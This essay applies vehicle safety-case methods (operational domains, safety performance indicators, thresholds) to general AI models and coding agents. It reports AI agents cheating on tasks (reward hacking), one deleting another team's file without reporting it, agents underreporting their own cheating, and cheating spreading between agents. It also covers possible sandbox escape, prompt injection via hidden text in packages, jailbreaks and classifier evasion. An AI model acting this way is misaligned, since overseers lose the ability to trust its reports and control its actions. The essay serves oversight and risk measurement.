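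The categories are also more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. Protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could be harmed, not operating conditions. An assessor can use "human health" to look for hazards, but not to decide whether a question about vitamins is inside the domain. In Shakeri's terms, Khlaaf provides attributes for the whole operational domain, and the developer still has to write the specification that selects the ODD from it. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, arguing that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

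### Why requests are harder to limit than roads

Users of a general model choose its tasks after release, while a taxi company chooses its streets before the service opens. Specifying the domain in advance may even defeat the purpose of using such a model, which learns from examples what nobody could write down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft with cameras, points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot specify the operating domain well.

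*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a partial solution by deriving the operating domain from recorded data. For a chatbot, the records would be past conversations. These would describe current users fairly well but would be a poor basis for predicting what people will ask once the model gains a new ability.

Some users are also adversaries who, unlike bad weather, search for gaps in an ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it to produce racist messages within a day, and Microsoft shut it down.

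When people deliberately search for failures, past failure rates become a worse guide to future ones. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. Someone who uses a program to try 100,000 different prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then publish it for others to use. Last month's failure rate among ordinary users would not have predicted this. Past snowfall is a better guide to future snowfall, because snow does not become more common when a vehicle handles it badly.

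Tools and permissions can change too. A model that only writes text cannot delete a customer database, but the same model with the database password can. An operator can connect a new tool in minutes without altering the model, and the safety argument for the old setup may then no longer apply.

A more capable model may also be able to do things that the stated domain never mentions. For example, an operator might argue that an agent cannot get out of its sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. That may no longer be true once a newer model replaces the current one, even if the tools, users and tasks stay the same. Since UL 4600 counts anything unmentioned as included, the operator's argument would have to cover abilities that nobody has discovered yet.

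These difficulties make a single fixed domain for a general model look unrealistic. They are less serious for a particular system built around the model, because its operator can control who uses the system and what it can access.

### Claims about a model and claims about its use

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion by considering what information is available to a safeguard inside a general model. A request for a language model to rewrite an essay could come from a person improving their English or from a student committing plagiarism, and might be worded identically in both cases. A tutoring application has a better chance of detecting the misuse, because its builder knows that the users are students doing schoolwork.

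In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby attributed many failures of language models to the lack of a proper model of the world. That diagnosis is open to dispute, but the essay example doesn't depend on it, because even a perfect understanding of the essay would not include the person's reason for wanting it rewritten.

They also point out that a general model should have stronger assurance than any one application it supports, because it faces more demands, but its generality makes that assurance harder to get. They recommend that model developers provide programming "hooks" through which application builders can add their own guards. This resembles their proposal to match a vehicle's guards to micro-ODDs, with applications in place of types of road.

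*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places claims about the model within a larger argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level concerns ethics, including whether the people who bear the risks also receive some of the benefits. The next level concerns the safety of the whole system in its setting, and the level below that concerns the AI models inside the system. The system argument reuses the University of York's pair of claims about operation inside and outside the defined context.

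A model for treating sepsis shows why the context matters. Researchers trained it to recommend treatments, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can harm the patient. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, its rate fell to 8%. They knew to measure dose changes because they had started from a hazard in the hospital.

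The context also has to describe the work people actually do. Habli and colleagues discuss an intensive care unit where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse starts an infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start immediately and write the prescription later. A developer who copied the operating domain from the procedure would leave out these cases, and an AI system that required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment.

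Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are a concern in any context. Habli and colleagues think developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, and assess the safety risk once they know where it will operate. They also argue that a model cannot cause a biological attack alone, because someone must have the intention and the materials. This is true, but a company with millions of anonymous users has to assume that a few of them have bad intentions.

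The BIG argument explains better than Bloomfield and Rushby do how claims about models and systems fit together. It does not explain how to write the "defined context" for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems.

### Three places to draw the boundary

The developer can follow Khlaaf and state an operating domain for one kind of work. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "agent operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules that must always hold, regulations, and level of autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag suspicious transactions, file two types of official report and refer cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. One safety rule forbids it to tell a customer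 that it has filed a suspicious-activity report about them.

Software can enforce the ban on approving loans by giving the agent no way to approve one. The secrecy rule is harder to enforce, because an email might reveal the report without mentioning it. Another AI system could screen the emails, but it would make mistakes. A rule that customers may use the agent only for lawful purposes is just a usage policy unless something checks their purposes.

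Tuan and Sanyal compared ways of generating test scenarios for such agents. Scenarios based on a formal description of the industry covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, while scenarios based on invented users covered 33%.

They also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a wrongly configured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Screening names against the list was part of the agent's job, so a check of its permissions and subject area would have found nothing wrong, just as a check against an ODD with no attribute for smoke would not detect smoke.

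The operator can instead state limits **per deployment**, for one installation of a model with particular users, tools, permissions and rate limits. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) describes it as the layer through which the model receives information, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects the outside world. Many of the limits can be built into this layer.

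Several recent proposals take this approach. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a written authorisation for each deployment that records its scope, permissions, controls and the people responsible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases an agent's permitted autonomy on its whole operating environment, including the organisation around it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an outside body issue certificates stating the most autonomy an agent may have with a given model, instructions, tools and surroundings.

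Autonomy needs its own limit because it differs from permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the two separately, so an agent could be permitted to help make payments only by proposing them to a person.

The operating domain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ODD in the driving sense. It covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, circumstances such as the time of day, rules about authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, the system limits the agent's autonomy, its tools and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there, and it slows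 the robot in a dim corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues make a safety argument with three layers, which check the plan, the surroundings and the robot's movements. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 97% of the time, because their failure rates add up to 3%. The paper warns that developers must estimate these rates again whenever they replace the underlying model.

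A narrow deployment can use a general model. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes automated laboratories in which a general model plans experiments and a separate layer checks the plans against an ODD before the instruments carry them out.

Rate limits are useful because they cap the number of chances an agent has to cause damage. If 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions causes damage and the agent is limited to 200 actions a day, the operator should expect damage about once every 50 days. A thousand such agents would cause damage about 20 times a day. The operator can enforce the limit exactly on each agent, but a user can get around it by opening many accounts.

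The World Economic Forum notes that one flaw in a shared model can affect all of an organisation's agents at once, so separate deployments do not fail independently. Employees may also build unauthorised agents. The Forum wants such an agent to enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences. Until then, it may have no stated domain.

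The developer can also make a claim **per hazard**, covering one kind of harm in every use, such as "the model does not give significant help to someone making a biological weapon". The developer then doesn't need to predict users' tasks. In Habli and colleagues' argument for general models, the developer must show, for each dangerous capability, either that the model cannot cause the unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

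The developer can filter training data, train the model to refuse, and screen requests and answers on its own servers. A ban in the terms of service is only a usage policy. If users can download the model, they can run it without the screening, so the developer must rely mainly on what the model is unable to do.

This boundary works for harms that are recognisable from the content alone, but not for plagiarism, where the same help is harmless for one person and dishonest for another. It also covers only the hazards the developer has listed.

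| Boundary | What software can enforce | What is only a usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| One application | Which actions are available and, less reliably, which subjects the system will discuss | That people use it for the intended work |
| One deployment | Users' accounts, tools, permissions, network access, running time and rate limits | What people do with the results, and how carefully they supervise |
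| One hazard in all uses | Refusals and screening, both with some errors | That users do not seek the harmful help |

For agents, the deployment boundary is the best counterpart to an ODD, because the operator can enforce much of it and test whether it holds. It gives less protection with a public chatbot, since restricting the chatbot's tools does little to limit what users ask, so the safety case has to rely more on claims about particular hazards. In both cases, the developer needs to study the application to find out which hazards matter.

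### A domain for a coding agent

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classifies command-line coding agents as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A company can restrict such an agent to a much narrower domain. The table gives a hypothetical operating domain for an agent that works on a company's invoicing software.

| Attribute | Limit | How the company enforces it | What it still has to assume |
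|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Bug fixes and small features described in a ticket | The agent starts only from a ticket | The ticket describes legitimate work |
| Code | One repository, where the agent writes only to its own drafts | Access permissions | Nobody moves more sensitive code there |
| Tools | Editing files, searching code and running tests | A sandbox with no other tools | The agent cannot get out of the sandbox |
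| Network | One internal server that supplies software packages | Firewall | The packages are safe |
| Data | No customer records or passwords | Automatic scan before each task | The scan finds them all |
| Users | 40 of the company's programmers | Company login | They do not misuse the agent |
| Autonomy | 2 hours before a checkpoint, and 20 proposed changes a day, each needing a person's approval | Timer, counter and approval system | The reviewer understands each change |
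| Model | One named version with fixed instructions | Configuration file | The supplier does not alter that version |

For tools, the company can reverse UL 4600's default and exclude whatever it does not list, because it can make every unlisted tool unavailable. A taxi company cannot do this with weather it forgot to list. The software company likewise cannot block every kind of ticket request it did not list, so any request that the table does not exclude remains inside the domain.

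The list of tools is also less restrictive than it looks, because an agent that can edit files and run tests can write almost any program into a test and run it. Much of the protection therefore comes from the sandbox and the firewall, and the company should test those against the most capable model it plans to use. The domain should specify the model version because a new version might be able to escape a sandbox that contained the old one.

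As with speed and rain, some limits have to be combined. A software package could contain hidden text telling the agent to send the company's code to an outside address, and the agent might follow that instruction. The domain should therefore exclude any situation in which the agent both reads text from outside the company and can send data out. The firewall enforces this rule for now. Opening the network later so that the agent can read online manuals may look like a minor change, but it would break the rule.

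The limit of 20 changes a day leaves time for careful human review. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, one reviewer needs 6 hours and 40 minutes for 20 changes. At 60 changes a day, the company would need three reviewers, or the reviews would become less careful. The approval system can show that someone clicked "approve", but not that they read the code.

### When people ask for medical advice anyway

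A developer who excludes medical advice from a public chatbot's domain would have to justify the exclusion, just as with snow. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, because some people will ask anyway. The argument might look like this, with possible evidence in brackets:

- Excluding medical advice does not itself create unacceptable risk.
  - The developer knows roughly how many people ask for it (samples of conversations).
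  - The chatbot recognises almost all such requests, including indirect ones (tests and expert review).
  - Its response leaves these people acceptably safe (medical review and follow-up studies).
  - People who rephrase a refused request rarely get unsafe advice (tests with repeated attempts).

Requests are hard to recognise because people can ask for medical advice without appearing to. Someone might ask for a translation of a medicine leaflet, a meal plan for a parent who takes blood thinners, or a story in which a character works out a dose. The developer also cannot rely on users to notice bad advice. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a lay person is unlikely to be able to check an explanation from an "AI doctor".

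A refusal can also cause harm, much as stopping in a traffic lane can. A person with chest pain who is told only "I can't give medical advice" may wait too long to call an ambulance. A better response would decline to diagnose the problem but urge the person to call emergency services. Recognising a possible emergency requires some medical judgment, so the developer can't completely exclude medicine from the chatbot's operating domain.

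Some invented figures show how the risks compare. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask the chatbot for medical advice, and it recognises and refuses 98% of the requests but answers the other 200. If 1 in 1,000 of these unintended answers causes serious harm, they cause 0.2 cases a day. If 1 in 100,000 refusals causes serious harm through delay, the 9,800 refusals add 0.098. With the exclusion in place, there would be about 109 cases of serious harm a year.

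Now suppose the developer includes medical advice in the domain, tests it thoroughly, and reduces serious harm to 1 in 50,000 answers. At 10,000 answers a day, that is 73 cases a year. On these figures, excluding medical advice is more dangerous than including it. With other figures, excluding it would be safer, so the developer needs evidence that a narrower domain reduces the risk.

The calculation also assumes that everyone asks once. If everyone who is refused tries again, up to three attempts in all, and the chatbot has the same 2% chance of missing each attempt, almost 6% of people will get an unintended answer instead of 2%. The real figure could be higher, because people learn from each refusal which wording to avoid.

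The coding agent's case seems easier, since few programmers will ask it about their health. But if the company starts making software for hospital infusion pumps and adds that code to the repository, the agent could write a faulty dose calculation without anyone having asked for medical advice. A filter for medical questions might miss this, so the company would do better to deny the agent access to the dose-calculation code.

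## Choosing indicators for general AI

The coding agent's operating domain depends on assumptions that software cannot enforce, for example that a reviewer understands each change before approving it. SPIs could test such assumptions. AI developers and outside testers already publish many measurements, but few come with a claim and a threshold at which the result would refute it.

### From a cheating score to an SPI

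The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

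The coding agent may propose 20 changes a day, or 5,000 in a working year of 250 days. If the test rates carried over to this work, the company should expect about 40 cheats a year from GPT-6.2 Astra, 205 from Claude Fable 5.2 and 3,140 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores can therefore help the company choose a model, but they are not SPIs for its safety case, because they come from tasks that Gray Swan wrote and include no limit at which the company must act.

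To make cheating an SPI, the company could claim that the agent cheats on no more than 2% of its tickets, set 2% as the threshold, and measure cheating on real tickets. Gray Swan's score could support the claim before the agent starts work, but the rate might be different in use for several reasons.

The average hides differences between tasks. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see it cheat constantly. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above or below 2%.

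Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the agent and its environment, and the company could change it by altering either one.

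The company also has to define cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or that the rules ban. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 cybersecurity test runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Comparing this figure with Gray Swan's would mean little, because the tasks and definitions differ.

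Cheating on real tickets is hard to count. Asking the agent is unreliable, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable, so he builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. The company could do the same by leaving the expected test answers in a file that an honest agent has no reason to open, and logging each time an agent opens it. This gives a definite count, but only of one kind of cheating.

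### Key risk indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for the most capable models. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. It then chooses key risk indicators (KRIs), which signal how dangerous the model is, and key control indicators (KCIs), which signal how well the safeguards work. Once a KRI reaches its threshold, the developer must meet the matching KCI threshold or pause development.

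In their example, which they describe as fictional, a model that scores 60% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench requires a certain level of security.

Crossing a KRI threshold does not necessarily refute a claim in the safety case, because the developer may have expected the model to improve and prepared stronger safeguards. A KRI works as an SPI if the safety case claims that the model lacks an ability. For example, a score of 60% refutes the claim that the model is too weak at hacking to need the stricter security.

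KCIs fit the definition more directly, because each one tests a claim about a safeguard. Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, counting the interactions per month in which someone jailbreaks the model, meaning they get it to ignore its safeguards. This count gives an idea of how much harm may be occurring. But if it doubles, the developer can't tell whether the safeguards have weakened or more people are trying unless it also knows the number of attempts.

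The hardest step is connecting a threshold to harm. American aviation rules define the threshold in terms of harm, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, so Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to make an attack noticeably more likely. They acknowledge that these links are still hard to quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be.

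Some developers do not state a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy at 22% for its key risk indicators. The policy lists biology benchmarks but sets no accuracy level that would cause concern, so no result could count as a violation.

Campos and colleagues also want developers to measure some key risk indicators (KRIs) after release, for instance by using logs of requests to the model to track real incidents. These measurements could show that the developers originally underestimated the risk.

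### Five indicators for the coding agent

Suppose a large company runs 50 of the coding agents, each on its own repository, and they propose about 20,000 changes a month. The table lists five possible SPIs with invented thresholds. Each proposed change counts as one task.

| Indicator | Claim | Metric | Threshold | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | The agents rarely try to exceed their permissions and never succeed | Blocked attempts in sandbox and firewall logs, and successes in separate network records | 5 attempts per 10,000 tasks, and no successes | Return to the previous model, or stop every agent after a success |
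| Cheating | The agents cheat on no more than 2% of tasks | Cheats that experts find in a random sample of 500 changes a month | 10 in 500 | Give the affected kinds of ticket back to programmers and fix the tests |
| Careful review, an assumption about users | Reviewers catch at least 80% of serious faults | Planted faults that reviewers approve | 20 in 100 | Give each reviewer fewer changes, or add an automatic check |
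| Prediction | Tests before release predict how often the agents misbehave in use | Rate in use divided by predicted rate, for each common kind of misbehaviour | 3 | Distrust the other test results and limit the new model to a few repositories |
| Customer faults | Approved changes rarely cause serious invoicing errors | Serious errors that engineers trace to an agent's change | 1 per 10,000 approved changes | Undo the change and find out why no other indicator gave a warning |

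Only the last indicator is lagging. A blocked attempt to exceed permissions does no damage, but the company can still learn from it. The company needs the separate network records because an agent that got out of its sandbox might leave no trace in the sandbox's log.

At 20 minutes per change, reviewing the monthly cheating sample takes about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time expert. The sample is large enough to distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks would exceed the limit by chance less than once in 300 months, while one that cheats on 4.1% would exceed it in more than 99 months out of 100. But if the experts recognise only half of the cheats, the second agent would stay within the limit more than half the time.

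The assumption about reviewers deserves a test because good evidence suggests that people approve agents' actions too easily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this effect "approval fatigue".

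An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the invoicing company's programmers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with the classifier. Even so, people would have to block such commands about six times as often in their own work to reach the 80% in the table. The invoicing company can plant faults in the same way, as long as its software removes any that a reviewer approves.

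Anthropic also has field data. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the users and tasks in the two groups may have differed.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

The prediction indicator has a precedent at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare predicted and actual rates.

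The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half. OpenAI also tests some kinds of forbidden content with deliberately difficult prompts. For those kinds, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while scores on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is a reason not to use a score on difficult prompts as a forecast.

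The predicted rates were less impressive, generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed most. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

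That result would clearly violate a threshold of 3. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, and much less to changes in what people asked. They estimate that a perfect simulation of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A threshold of 3 therefore looks achievable but stricter than current methods can reliably meet.

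### A few dangers among a billion conversations

A 21-fold error in a common misbehaviour soon shows up in real use. Much rarer dangers are harder to count. Suppose that users have a billion conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them are truly dangerous. A detector has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous conversations, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 0.9 = 90 dangerous conversations found

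999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

About 1 flag in 11,000 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people.

The detector's figures are optimistic. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's own results for the coding classifier. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and misses 17% of "overeager" ones, where the agent exceeds what the user asked for. At those rates, a detector would find 83 of the 100 dangerous conversations and raise 4 million false alarms. The classifier is still useful for coding if overeager actions are much more common than dangerous conversations. If 1 action in 1,000 were overeager, about one in six of the classifier's blocks would be correct.

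A second detector can reduce the number of conversations people have to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 false alarms, which would take 90 hours to review. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a harmless conversation that triggers one detector, such as a chemistry lesson, is likely to trigger another.

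If reviewers read every flag and judge correctly, they can establish that there were at least 90 dangerous conversations. This would refute a claim that there were fewer than 50, but it would not show how many the detector missed.

Sampling the unflagged conversations hardly helps. A random sample of 100,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of the 10 dangerous conversations that the detector missed. If reviewers found none in the sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30,000 remain among the billion. To reduce that limit to 10, they would have to read 300 million conversations without finding a dangerous one.

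Sampling works much better for common problems. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000 conversations, and calculator hacking occurred at well above that rate. The dangerous conversations occur at a rate of 100 in a billion, which is 300 times lower than the threshold.

To estimate what the detector misses, the developer needs dangerous conversations from another source. Experts can write some, but real attackers may disguise their requests better. Reports from users or the police would be more realistic. If such reports revealed 20 dangerous conversations and the detector had flagged 18 of them, its estimated recall would be about 90%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The estimate would also be too high if people mainly report obvious cases.

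For very rare dangers, a claim about the detector's recall on newly collected cases is a better SPI than one about the total number of dangerous conversations.

### Harm the provider cannot see

A robotaxi is there when it crashes, but a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice gets hurt somewhere else, perhaps weeks later, so the provider may have a record of the conversation but not of the outcome. Developers can partly fill this gap by collecting evidence from people who see the outcome, as the Austin school district did with its cameras. For example, a hospital or bank that uses an AI system can record the results and report them to the developer.

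Public reports are less useful for estimating failure rates. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a complete count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them severe, but nobody has verified them. The number of tasks the agents completed without trouble is also unknown, so a rise in reports might only mean that more people are using agents.

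Conversations sometimes contain evidence of harm. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses people's responses to find failures that nobody was looking for. For example, a user who writes "you deleted my files" is effectively reporting an incident. This method would miss harms that the user doesn't notice, such as a subtle error in a contract.

When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own computers, and the developer receives no data from that use. Companies that host the model for customers can share their figures, though people with bad intentions may avoid those companies. Public collections of conversations are another substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explore this for evaluators without access to private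 logs, and Williams and colleagues found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative predictions.

The original version of released weights never changes, so outsiders can keep adding evidence about it for years. However, users can modify their copies, and the developer cannot recall them. The safety case therefore has to rely on evidence from before the release, including tests of versions from which experts have removed the safeguards.

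Privacy limits data collection even when the provider runs the model. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software. These exclusions protect users but leave out much serious work, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat.

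A provider can get some information from conversations without anyone reading them individually. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations and having an AI model label the groups. A business customer could also run the indicators on its own computers and send the developer only the totals. The totals are enough to detect a violation, but engineers usually need the details to find its cause.

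### Copies, attackers and catastrophes

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures, such as many copies of one model going wrong together, among the ways a general model could cause severe harm. The 50 coding agents might complete 20,000 tasks in a month without a serious fault, then all make the same mistake when a common software package changes.

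Agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheats spread even when they were rejected, and 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

The company can limit the damage by giving each new model to five agents first and removing rejected cheats from any record that other agents read. It should judge a clean record by the variety of conditions it covers as well as the number of tasks. Shared flaws have a benefit, because a failure in one copy can reveal a problem in all of them, which a single repair can fix.

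Attackers pose a different problem, since they change their methods when a safeguard works. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of figures, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. The success rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. A better metric would be the time a skilled attacker needs to succeed for the first time, which the developer can keep measuring by paying new people to try.

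Repairs can also work against attacks the developer has not seen. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, shared successful attacks on Anthropic's coding classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is encouraging, but the attacks were not adapted to the new version, and a determined attacker's would be.

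Lagging indicators are least useful against catastrophes, because the first event may kill thousands of people. The developer has to measure the steps that come before the harm. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon must first get past its safeguards and then obtain correct instructions. If skilled testers get past the safeguards in 1% of attempts, and experts judge 10% of the resulting answers to be useful, about 1 attempt in 1,000 provides real help. The developer can set a threshold for each step and test both without waiting for an attack.

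This reply is only partly convincing, because no catastrophic losses have occurred to check these leading indicators against. Nobody can confirm how many useful answers would lead to one attack, so the thresholds need a wide margin. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks, even those they cannot yet measure, which at least keeps unmeasured risks in the safety case.

A developer can also limit the harm from an unexpected failure by starting with few users. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave a small number of its staff access to a model that works alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and restored limited access. Rare failures take longer to appear with few users, but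 the developer has a chance to find the more common ones before millions of people depend on the model.

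## Who sets the thresholds, who checks and who sees the data

OpenAI ran that trial alone, choosing the conditions, reading the results and deciding when to restore access. Whether outsiders can rely on such a process depends on who decides how much risk is acceptable, who assesses the safety argument, who receives data from the field, and who can stop the system. Regulators have answered these four questions more fully for vehicles than for general AI.

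### What UL 4600 leaves to the developer

UL 4600 is a consensus standard, so companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The developer defines acceptable risk in the safety case and derives the SPI thresholds from that definition. The assessor must be independent but can be an employee of the developer.

The developer also decides who sees the result. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a company does not have to reveal any technical information from its safety case to the public or to another company. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not the contents of the safety case.

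Suppose two taxi companies each drive 18 million km a year. One allows an injury every 5 million km and the other an injury every 1 million km. If both just meet their limits, the first will cause about 4 injuries a year and the second 18. Both assessment reports could state full conformance, and a city reading them would not learn of this difference. The city would have to require both companies to disclose their thresholds and SPI results as a condition of operating.

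The standard gives nobody outside the company the power to stop its vehicles, so that power has to come from law. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the American agency NHTSA planned to address unreasonable risks by using its authority to investigate defects and have companies remedy them, which generally means acting after the vehicles are on the road.

### What binding vehicle rules add

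In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for automated driving in two parallel texts. One is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is for countries without such approval, such as the United States. Under the second text, each signatory starts its own national process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

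UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the official notice for the approval regulation gave countries six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

The regulation requires the driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but it sets no numerical threshold. The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this safety level. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a human driver, list the behaviours a good driver shows, or combine several methods.

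GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a statement to the forum by a co-chair of the drafting group that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules resemble UL 4600 in this respect, and the manufacturer still proposes most of the detailed criteria.

The larger change is that someone outside the company checks the work. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, evaluates the safety case and can run its own tests. It can also refuse or withdraw approval. The draft also called for an independent reviewer, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, pointed out that the draft left unclear whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

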